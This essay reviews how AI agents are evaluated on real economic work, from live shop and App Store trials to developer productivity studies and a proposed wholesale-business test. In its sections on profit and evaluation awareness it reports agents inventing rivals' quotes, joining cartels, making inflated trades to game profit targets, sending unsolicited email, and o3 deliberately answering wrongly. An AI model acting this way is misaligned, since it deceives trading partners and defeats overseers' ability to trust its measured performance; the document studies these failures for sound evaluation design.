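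Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that counting the crash as somebody else's fault was a judgement call. It makes sense for measuring what the model can do, but a business that relied on the agent would still have had to restart it. The trial also didn't test one of the hardest parts of the task. Apple raised no substantial objections, so the agent never had to respond to a rejection by working out what the reviewer wanted, changing the app and perhaps arguing its case.

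### A compiler and a village

The C compiler that Carlini's team of agents wrote can compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People disagreed sharply about how impressive this was. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics thought the result was worse than what a competent compiler engineer would have produced. The project's public list of known problems supports the critics on quality. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the experiment came with no clear statement of what it was measuring, so both sides could be right. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time towards a precisely specified goal, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software a company would want to maintain.

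In AI Village, several agents pursue open-ended goals together, and at one point they tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. An isolated test environment would have contained the damage but also hidden the problem, because the emails would have had no real recipients.

Kapoor and colleagues planned further trials in AI research, AI governance, complex software engineering and physical tasks.

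### What one run can show

The App Store trial showed that an agent could get an app through Apple's review with very little help, which had been reasonable to doubt. But a single success doesn't establish how often the agent would succeed, since even an agent with a true success rate of 5% will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 80%, the researchers would need 14 successes in a row (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04), which would cost about $14,000 at the price of the first.

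Ranking agents is even harder. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, and each gets one attempt. There is only a 36% chance (0.9 × 0.4) that the better agent succeeds and the other fails. They get the same result 58% of the time, and the worse agent appears to win the remaining 6%.

Published successes can mislead even if each report is accurate. If ten groups try something that works one time in ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Readers who hear only from the groups that succeeded will think the task is much easier than it is.

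Failures are no easier to interpret. Andon Market's losses don't show that agents can't run a shop, because the location, the rent or Andon Labs' choice of model might have caused them. The company also plans to replace the model whenever a better one appears, so if the store makes a profit in its third year, nobody will be able to tell how much of the change came from the new model and how much from regular customers or a better range of products.

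A long run does contain more than one piece of evidence, however. Seymour Cash ruled on more than 900 requests for leniency, enough to establish that this agent, in this shop, granted them readily. This is a good reason to read the logs, although they can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues admit that even automated analysis may miss something important.

Many of these reports also come from people with a stake in the result. Anthropic supplied the model for Project Vend and described its performance. Andon Labs is inviting businesses to join a waiting list for Pion, the platform its own agents run on, and plans to charge fees linked to earnings. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to market the company behind it. The SFGATE reporter complained that humans still had to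 approve Luna's decisions and that the experiment couldn't yield proper results.

The criticism of the headline claims is fair, because an AI-run store that needs humans to remind it of its own rules is a weaker demonstration than the name suggests. But both companies have published many embarrassing details, and a firm that wanted only to advertise would be unlikely to disclose the metal cubes or its store's losses. This isn't proof of candour, since funny failures also attract attention. Independent visits help, but one reporter finding the shop empty on one weekday afternoon is also a small sample.

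Anthropic defends Project Vend by arguing that simulations are limited and that a real shop exposes an agent to situations nobody would have thought to include. The onion contract is a good example, since a designer would have had to know the law already to think of testing for it. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that the weaknesses of single runs can be fully overcome. To address the problem of self-reporting, they released the complete logs of the App Store trial, so anyone who doubts their account of the phone number or the five interventions can check it.

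## What benchmark scores predict about economic results

A live trial such as Andon Market takes months and tests one agent in one shop. Benchmark scores cost little to produce and exist for nearly every model, so they would be useful if they predicted economic results even roughly. Predictive validity is how well a test's scores predict a separately measured outcome. Suppose 20 agents take a bookkeeping test and then each runs a shop for three months. If the agents with higher scores make more profit, the test has predictive validity for running a shop, even though it includes no customers or suppliers.

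A score should also add to what people already know. Better models tend to do better at most things, so a bookkeeping score might predict profit only because it reflects general ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the extra information incremental validity. A common way to measure it is:

incremental validity = R²(general ability and test score) − R²(general ability alone)

Here R² is the share of the differences in profit that the predictors account for. If general ability alone accounts for 50% and adding the bookkeeping score raises this to 52%, the score adds little to the prediction.

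Researchers have rarely checked whether benchmark scores predict economic results. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented uses of AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong scores often weren't reliably useful in practice. These cases show that the gap exists, but not how common it is. Checking benchmarks against one another isn't enough either. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that structural and predictive tests of validity disagree about economic benchmarks.

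Even a good measure of ability may forecast economic results poorly, because a lot has to happen between a model's score and a firm's accounts:

- **From score to finished task.** People may give the model unsuitable work, or spend the time it saves on checking its answers.
- **From finished tasks to a firm's output.** Finished work may wait for a reviewer, or for other work that nobody has sped up.
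- **From output to revenue.** Customers may not want more of the product, or competitors may make the same savings and cut their prices.
- **From output to employment.** If each employee produces 25% more, the firm can make the same amount with 20% fewer people, or keep everybody and sell 25% more.

### Developers with and without AI

Most of the field evidence is about software developers, who adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. It mainly covers people working with AI, so it is less informative about agents working alone.

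In three early experiments at companies, with 4,867 developers, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that an AI assistant that suggested code increased the number of completed tasks by 26% (standard error 10.3). METR got the opposite result in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

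That trial is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

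METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If all tasks took equally long without AI, and AI halved the time for 40% of them and made no difference to the rest, it would save 20% overall. But if developers withheld half the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would measure a saving of only 12.5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

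The same problem may have affected the original trial. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they submitted well-defined tasks and held back large, open-ended ones, although AI might have helped more with those. A field trial can therefore end up with the same kind of tasks as a benchmark.

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem but introduces others. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase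 in value on two or more questions. METR was able to inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

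AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use, but acknowledge that the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI.

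There is little sign here that the target led people to split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. These figures don't show whether the extra code was worth having.

Reviewing became the bottleneck, as the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that figure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

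He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects, the gain was 12% and could have been chance. The smaller gain in older projects may help explain why METR's first trial, on mature open-source projects, found a slowdown. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request.

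### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at each stage from lines of code to releases (published versions of a program). They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier who never adopted it. The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

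| Measure of output | Tools that complete code as the developer types | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Together, the tools (including agents that work unattended) increased commits by 180% and projects by 50%. Releases rose by 30%, but this figure excludes unattended agents because they can't publish releases themselves.

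These figures average each developer's percentage change, and that average can be much larger than the percentage change in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55% but the total rises by only 11%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active. Some of the rise may also come from developers adopting agents during busy periods. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, made 23% more commits, so this effect probably adds no more than 23%.

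To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values that fit their data best, the output of a stage is:

output = (0.75 × u⁻³ + 0.25 × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here u is the output of the previous stage and h is human effort, both relative to their levels before AI. If h stays at 1, doubling u raises output by 43%, and unlimited u raises it by only 59%. Over the five steps from lines of code to releases, a tool that only wrote code could raise releases by at most about 9%, however much it wrote. The agents' 20% is higher, which fits the researchers' view that agents also help with later stages. They describe the model as highly stylised, so the 9% illustrates the argument rather than setting a firm limit.

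More app releases don't necessarily mean more users. An agent's breathing-exercise app that passes Apple's review adds to the number of new apps whether or not anybody wants it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by the number of ratings, didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

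The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, where AI might save money without affecting download counts.

### Earnings and jobs

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Eighty percent of respondents who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of all respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations were using AI widely.

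The flat 37% does not rule out growth in AI's effect on earnings, because a firm where AI's contribution rose from 1% to 4% of earnings would be counted the same way in both years. The share reporting a significant effect, of at least 5% of earnings, was also flat at about 6%, which suggests that few firms had made such large gains. However, respondents estimated these effects themselves, and it is hard to know what a firm would have earned without AI.

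Earnings can also stay flat while AI creates a lot of value. If every café in a city uses AI to cut its costs by 10% and competition makes them lower their prices, customers get the benefit and the cafés' profits barely change. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had built software with AI coding tools instead of buying it. Each such decision may save the organisation money, but a software company loses a sale.

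Employment has changed less than respondents expected. In 2025, 32% predicted that AI would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, about half that share reported a reduction.

### Evidence that scores do predict

Scores and practical ability have risen together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined results from many benchmarks into one capability score for each model, and found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since about March 2024 as before. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Agents now routinely complete some tasks they used to fail. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 464* that good scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of short computer tasks, rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% a year later. Tasks in OSWorld's successor typically take a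 person 1.6 hours instead of two minutes, and the best agent he reports fully completes 20.6% of them.

However, almost everything about AI has risen since 2024, so any two measures of it will be correlated over time. A jump in scores followed by a jump in output would be more convincing evidence. Demirer and colleagues found something like this among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These developers' gains were steady while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5, which had also done well on benchmarks. Gains from a code-completion tool whose underlying model didn't change showed no such rise.

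He and colleagues urge caution about this kind of evidence. They tested for jumps in output after three model releases and after a made-up release in August 2025, and the made-up release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Output at their company was rising so steadily that almost any date would have looked important. He and colleagues also found that developers' gains grew with their accumulated use of AI, whereas Demirer and colleagues mainly credit better models. Both could be true. Randomly assigning models to developers would have separated the two explanations, but neither study did this.

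Benchmark scores seem useful for predicting that next year's models will do more paid work than this year's, but they are a weaker guide to which of two current models will be more useful. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, didn't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. These votes don't measure profit, so the finding is only indirect evidence about economic results.

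### The argument over bottlenecks

Capable agents can still produce weak economic results, because earnings also depend on things the agents don't control. Even a perfect programming agent can't make Apple review an app faster or give customers more time to use it. The flat earnings figure therefore doesn't show that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities.

Some bottlenecks reflect what AI can't yet do. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says that people have to step in for some tasks because AI isn't good at them. Deciding which app to build and convincing people to try it take judgement and persuasion, which coding benchmarks barely test. If agents are poor at these things, we would expect high coding scores alongside flat app use, and better agents would ease the bottleneck.

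Clark expects AI to improve faster than people can find work it can't do, and he expects organisations with few or no employees to take over parts of the economy. He asks what will happen to online employment when agents complete 80% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Demirer and colleagues also expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow if AI takes over later stages. They largely agree with Clark about the direction of change, but their results give a reason to expect delays, because making one stage ten times faster does little to speed up the whole process while people still do the next stage at their old speed.

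A firm can use AI to get around a bottleneck before anybody knows whether the AI is good enough. The software company in He and colleagues' study couldn't review all the new code by hand, so it let AI do much of the reviewing. Output kept rising, but that doesn't show that AI reviewed the code as well as the people it replaced.

### What usage records show

AI companies and researchers also sort people's conversations with chatbots by the work they involve. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) did this with public records of ChatGPT conversations. A model identified 789,768 English conversations related to work, and a search system matched them to tasks in O*NET, a database of what people do in different occupations. Arts, finance and computing were among the fields with the most use. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use for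 at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in an earlier study based on Anthropic's data.

These usage records measure adoption, meaning which tasks people bring to AI, but not how well it does them. If a shopkeeper asks for an email to a supplier, gets a bad draft and starts two new conversations to fix it, that counts as three uses, possibly without producing a usable email. A shopkeeper who gets a good draft at the first attempt may count only once. Low use can also mislead, because people may not use AI for a task it does well if their employer forbids it or they have never thought to ask. The records also come from users of a free service, some with models as old as GPT-3.5, so they may not represent workers in general.

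Somerstep and colleagues therefore measured capability separately. They generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios in nine occupations and had an agent based on the model Kimi K2.5 attempt them. The agent usually followed the right overall steps but got only about 60% of the required tool calls right. For these occupations, it could correctly carry out a larger share of scenarios than one would expect from the usage records. One weakness of this comparison is that Kimi K2.5 also wrote the scenarios, simulated the tools and played the user when the agent needed to ask a question.

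## How to evaluate an open-ended economic task

Benchmark scores are a weak guide to which of two current agents would run a business better, so an evaluator who needs to know has to have both run one. For example, each agent could get $20,000 and 90 days to run a small wholesale business, buying packaged coffee, tea and snacks from producers and selling them by the case to cafés and corner shops. All figures for this business are illustrative.

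*Business Arena* (2026), which introduces a simulated marketplace, describes the main difficulty as a tension between realism and ease of evaluation. Simplifying a market makes scoring easier but removes much of what makes business hard.

### Setting up the business

The evaluators first write down the claim they want to test: over 90 days, with at most two hours of human help a week, this agent adds at least as much value as an experienced wholesaler with the same capital. The claim could turn out to be false, and it limits what a success would mean. Passing would not show, for example, that the agent can hire staff or build a brand over five years.

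The agent gets an email account, a web browser, a spreadsheet and a bank account. A hired worker stores and delivers the goods but gives no advice. The agent may trade only in food and drink, and it may not borrow money.

It also needs people to buy from and sell to. Real firms react most naturally, but they can lose money in the test, and two agents will rarely deal with the same firms under the same conditions. The evaluators could instead hire people from the food trade to play suppliers and cafés, giving each supplier a private minimum price and each café a private budget. Paying these people according to how well they do would give them a reason to refuse bad offers.

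Other agents can play these roles more cheaply. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supply chain of two farms, two coffee roasters and two retailers. The model under test runs one roaster for 90 simulated days, and a second model runs the other five firms.

The evaluators withhold from the agents the suppliers' minimum prices, how much each café can sell and which suppliers are unreliable. In *CoffeeBench*, one farm delivers reliably, while the other has lower production costs but often ships late or sends less than was ordered, and agents have to learn this from experience. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents run up to four simulated online stores for a year. About a quarter of the suppliers are dishonest, and some of them seem ordinary until the goods arrive.

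The evaluators also schedule disruptions in secret. On a random day between 25 and 35, the supplier the agent has bought the most from permanently stops delivering. Between days 50 and 60, the file listing which customers owe money disappears, although the agent could rebuild it from old invoices. One other delivery comes two days late as a false alarm. The disruptions fall on the same dates for every agent, and the staff who deal with the agents don't know the dates.

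### Value added instead of profit

The main score is:

value added = revenue − purchases − computing − paid human time − harm to others

Purchases here means the cost of the goods sold, plus any loss on stock left over. (Economists usually count wages as part of value added. This score subtracts the cost of human time, because otherwise an agent that needed constant help would look as good as one that needed none.)

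| | Agent | Human wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $62,000 | $57,000 |
| Purchases | $50,000 | $46,000 |
| Profit before other costs | $12,000 | $11,000 |
| Computing | $1,800 | $100 |
| Paid human time at $40 an hour | $2,400 | $6,000 |
| Harm to others | $3,500 | $100 |
| **Value added** | **$4,300** | **$4,800** |

The agent makes $1,000 more profit than the human but adds $500 less value. Its $3,500 of harm might consist of refunds it owed but never paid, discounts it got by lying, and time suppliers spent on quotes for orders it never meant to place. If it gets a $400 discount by inventing a rival's offer, its profit and the harm both rise by $400, so the value it adds doesn't change.

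Profit from honest bargaining is harder to evaluate. In *CoffeeBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, partly because it paid the farms about $4 a kilogram for coffee while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues call this advantage largely a transfer from the farms rather than new value. A business owner would rightly count it as a gain, but a government that wants to know whether agents make the economy more productive should not. Evaluators should therefore report savings from bargaining separately.

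Some harms can't sensibly be given a price. If the agent threatens a customer or breaks into somebody's account, the run should count as a failure no matter how much money the agent made.

For the human baseline, perhaps ten experienced wholesalers would run the same business with the same capital, tools and disruptions. A simple program that follows fixed rules is a useful second baseline, because growth alone can look impressive. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated startup for 500 days. Three models ended their best runs with more than their initial $1 million, but a rule-based program did better than every model.

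### What profit alone rewards

Profit partly reflects luck. Suppose ten equally good agents each run the business once, and profits vary between runs with a standard deviation of $2,000. The most profitable agent will beat the average by about $3,100, and ranking the agents by profit would make it look like the best.

Profit can also come from deception. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers in its simulated vending contest, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model broke 11 truces with its rivals, and paid its customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six runs. None of this is visible in the final balances that TechFeed gives for a July round of the contest, about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $7,000 for Claude Opus 5. (The $11,182 average that Vending Times reported for Opus 5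 comes from a version without competitors.)

An agent can rank lower because it behaves better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models that had also deceived others to win. It also made less money than they did.

Sugiura and colleagues found a clearer case of the problem when they gave both roasters a profit target for 30 days. Two agents based on GPT-6 Astra each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times what it had cost. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 because the coffee it had bought stayed on its books as stock valued at $12,000.

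Agents made inflated trades like this in all three runs. When the researchers valued leftover stock at recent market prices, agents did so in only one of three runs. But the agents then tried to influence those prices. Near the end, they stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the valuation rule accepted. In the wholesale test, an outside buyer could bid for the leftover stock on day 91, and that bid would be harder to manipulate.

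The instructions also affect how an agent behaves. Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct in their main runs when the instructions set no targets, and adding one sentence that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the trades at inflated prices. Evaluators should therefore give the wholesale agent the instructions a normal owner would write, and publish them.

### Separate scores for the three abilities

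Value added doesn't show why an agent did well, so the evaluators should report persuasion, judgement and recovery separately. Fan and colleagues do something similar in *E-Commerce Bench*, with six other scores beside the final balance. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs that each started with 100,000 yuan:

| Model | Final assets (yuan) | Bargaining score | Spending that went to dishonest suppliers | Largest fall from peak assets | Bankrupt runs |
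|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431,000 | 0.67 | 18.5% | 28% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805,000 | 0.77 | 3.5% | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702,000 | 0.70 | 16.6% | 59% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259,000 | 0.81 | 0.1% | 19% | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of 18 models at bargaining and at avoiding fraud, yet it finished with less than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's assets. (Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose own model came first among those with openly available weights.)

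The wholesale test could measure bargaining with suppliers in the same way, because the evaluators know each supplier's minimum price:

bargaining score = (usual price − price paid) / (usual price − supplier's minimum)

If a case usually costs $30, the supplier would accept $20 and the agent pays $24, the agent has saved $6 of a possible $10 and scores 0.6. How well this score measures negotiating skill depends on how the suppliers bargain. In *E-Commerce Bench*, accepting the opening quote earns 0.50. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal, and the agent refused in 72 of those. Paid human suppliers could walk away more often. To measure how well the agent persuades customers, the evaluators could randomly assign cafés to the agent or to a human seller.

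An evaluation could test judgement by having the agent forecast each week's sales and having experts grade its largest orders without knowing how they turned out. To check whether agents learned from experience, Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on.

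To measure recovery, the evaluators would report how long the agent took to notice each disruption and return to normal, how much value it lost, and what it spent on the harmless late delivery.

### Sixty-three runs each

Suppose one agent really adds $1,000 more value than another on average. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference between the agents, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level takes this many runs per agent:

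n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

If σ = $2,000 and d = $1,000, each needs 2 × 7.84 × 4, or about 63 runs. Doing all 126 runs at once would require $2.52 million in starting capital, and the agents would compete for the same cafés. Doing them one after another would take 31 years.

The number of runs needed is also sensitive to the standard deviation, which nobody knows beforehand. If it were $3,000 instead of $2,000, each agent would need about 141 runs. Sugiura and colleagues ran each model three times and got standard deviations of $3,541 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $773 for GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet earned $1,556 more on average, but the standard error of that difference is about $2,100, so the experiment doesn't show which model is better. If those standard deviations were accurate, it would take about 43 runs of each model to find out.

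Detecting a large difference takes far fewer runs. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 is almost four times its standard error, although each model had only five runs.

Averages can also hide catastrophic failures. Two of GPT-5.5's runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any money from sales had become available, but its other runs did well enough to put it third overall. Five runs without a bankruptcy are weak evidence that an agent rarely goes bankrupt, because an agent with a 45% chance of bankruptcy in each run would still survive all five about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, 63 runs without a bankruptcy would rule out rates above about 5%.

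A simulation can reduce the number of runs needed to compare two agents by giving both the same weather and customers. If this makes their results correlate at 0.5, 32 pairs of runs are enough. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because much of the variation comes from the agents' own choices. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the economy follows the same rules every time and only the wording of suppliers' messages varies. Even so, Qwen3.7-Max finished one year with 6,290 yuan and another with 358,790.

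### Checking the simulation against real businesses

A 90-day run of *CoffeeBench* costs $124 on average for all six agents. At that price, 100 simulated runs for each of two agents would cost about $25,000 and measure the difference between them with a standard error of $283. Evaluators could then give each agent five live runs to check whether the simulation is right.

The live runs would be a weak check on the final result. They would have an 80% chance of detecting an error in the simulated difference only if that error was about $3,600 or more (2.8 × 2,000 × √(2/5 + 2/100)). A simulation could therefore put the wrong agent ahead by $1,000 and still appear consistent with the live runs.

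Checking individual parts of the simulation is more useful, because one live run contains many negotiations, deliveries and late payments. If the negotiations are fairly independent, ten live runs with 30 negotiations each would be roughly enough to show that real suppliers reject 30% of offers when simulated ones reject 20%. The evaluators could then correct the simulated suppliers and repeat all 200 runs.

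Errors in a simulation matter most where the agents differ. GPT-5.6 Sol could spend 18.5% of its money with dishonest suppliers and still come first, because many of them delivered most of the goods or charged prices that honest suppliers might also have charged. If real fraudsters took the money and sent nothing, the ranking might change. A simulation also makes lying about quotes look profitable if its suppliers never check them with each other.

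Live runs can reveal events that the simulation leaves out, such as when a customer of Anthropic's shop proposed an illegal onion contract. But five or ten live runs will miss most rare events, and running the simulation more often can't make up for that.

### Six recommendations for live tests

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations. They mainly want to know what an agent can do at its best, but the wholesale test compares ordinary results, so some of their advice needs adjusting.

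Their advice to specify which ability a test measures, and what would follow from success, applies well to the wholesale test. Without such a written claim, one reader could take a $4,300 result as proof that agents can replace managers, and another could dismiss it because the human did better.

They would let people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, as long as the evaluators record when, why and how people stepped in. In a business, it is hard to say which obstacles are unrelated. A person can reasonably step in if the bank freezes the account because it suspects a bot, but handling a disputed invoice is part of the job. The wholesale test charges for all human help, so the evaluators don't have to classify every obstacle, but they should still publish the record of interventions.

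Analysing and releasing the logs is harder here than it was for the App Store trial, because a wholesaler's emails contain other firms' prices and names. The evaluators could publish the agent's actions and give independent reviewers the full emails. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends first deciding what the logs should help establish: whether the score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did something dangerous.

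When searching logs for dangerous actions, which are rare, it is better to flag too many messages and check them by hand than to miss one. In the wholesale test, a program could pull out every message in which the agent mentions a rival's price, and a person could check whether the rival ever offered it. Evaluators can also use logs to find out whether a test was unfair to the agent. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had lowered the measured consistency of leading agents by nearly 50%. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for analyzing logs, with example code.

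Kapoor and colleagues also recommend real-time monitoring, for example by a second agent that flags anything unusual. This monitor could hold back any email to more than 20 addresses until a person has read it. A monitor based on the same model may share the agent's blind spots, as the AI manager of Anthropic's shop did, so a different model or a simple rule is safer.

Dry runs are meant to find faults in the set-up before they spoil the real results. A two-week rehearsal would show whether the agent can log in to the bank, but it might end before the first customer fails to pay. The evaluators should also run the full 90 days in simulation, where they can speed up time.

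The last recommendation is to report cost, which could decide the result. In the App Store trial, the agent initially cost $35 an hour while it waited for Apple's reply. At that rate, 90 days would cost $75,600, almost four times the business's capital. Even at the $3 an hour it later reached, the total would be $6,480, more than the value added in the example. The $1,800 in the table assumes an agent that costs less than a dollar an hour, so it would have to be idle most of the time. In *E-Commerce Bench*, computing costs don't affect the final assets.

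The six recommendations don't include a human baseline or a minimum number of runs. Leaving them out makes sense for an early warning, but a comparison between agents and people needs both.

### When the agent knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. An agent may behave better because it expects somebody to read its logs, or worse because it thinks no real supplier will be harmed. It may also do badly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because scoring too well would count against it.

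This matters more in the wholesale test than in the App Store trial, which mainly tested ability. The wholesale score includes harm to others, so it also measures behaviour. An agent that pays every refund during a trial might not do so afterwards.

Hiding the test would be difficult, because a supplier that fails exactly on day 30 is a clue. Future agents may also read published descriptions of earlier tests. It is probably better to tell the agent truthfully that this is a trial and that its orders have real consequences. The evaluators can then search its reasoning for mentions of the test and compare its behaviour in runs that contain such mentions with its behaviour in runs that don't. This comparison is only suggestive, since an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it.

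### Comparing one year with the next

A live test changes even if nobody edits it, because coffee prices rise, cafés close, and the web may contain advice from earlier runs. Suppose this year's best agent adds $3,000 and next year's adds $6,000. If evaluators rerun this year's agent next year and it adds $4,500, half of the apparent improvement came from changed conditions.

The agent for this comparison should use a model whose weights the evaluators can keep, because companies withdraw old models. The evaluators also need to repeat the human baseline, because next year's wholesalers may have AI tools. A frozen simulation is cheaper and gives a clearer trend, but as business conditions change, it becomes a less accurate test of running a current business.

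### Who pays

Ten live runs would tie up $200,000, some of which would be recovered. The ten human wholesalers would need another $200,000, plus wages, and the paid suppliers and café buyers might easily cost more than the computing. Few university groups can afford this every year.

AI developers can pay for these evaluations, but they benefit from good results. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to support outside evaluators with early access to models and legal protection for safety testing that might otherwise break the terms of service. Developers could also contribute to a common fund, as long as they can't choose the evaluators or stop publication. The evaluators should announce each test before it starts, so that a developer's bad result doesn't go unreported.

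### Protecting people outside the test

A live test can harm people who never agreed to take part. The AI Village agents that tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails would have wasted only a little of each recipient's time, but several tests in 2026 led to unauthorised actions on real computer systems. An agent that runs a business has money, an email account and a reason to contact strangers, so its evaluators need safeguards in place before the test starts.

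The agent should have only the permissions its work requires. It can use its own mailbox and the websites of approved suppliers, and its computer holds no passwords for anything else. The bank should enforce spending caps, instead of leaving them to the agent's instructions. With limits of $1,000 per order and $3,000 a day, the agent could lose at most 15% of its capital before somebody reviewed the day's orders. A person watching the live alerts must be able to stop the agent at once and cancel orders it has already placed.

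Safeguards can also hide bad decisions that the test should measure. If a spending cap blocks a foolish $9,000 order, the accounts look the same as if the agent had never tried to place it. Evaluators should therefore record blocked actions and count them against the agent's judgement, even though they did no damage.

Suppliers could agree in advance that some enquiries over the coming year will come from AI agents, without learning which ones. They would be paid for the time they spend on quotes and could withdraw at any time. Firms that agree may be more patient with agents than other firms, which would make the test somewhat easier. A café that hasn't agreed to take part should at least learn that it is dealing with an AI before it places an order.

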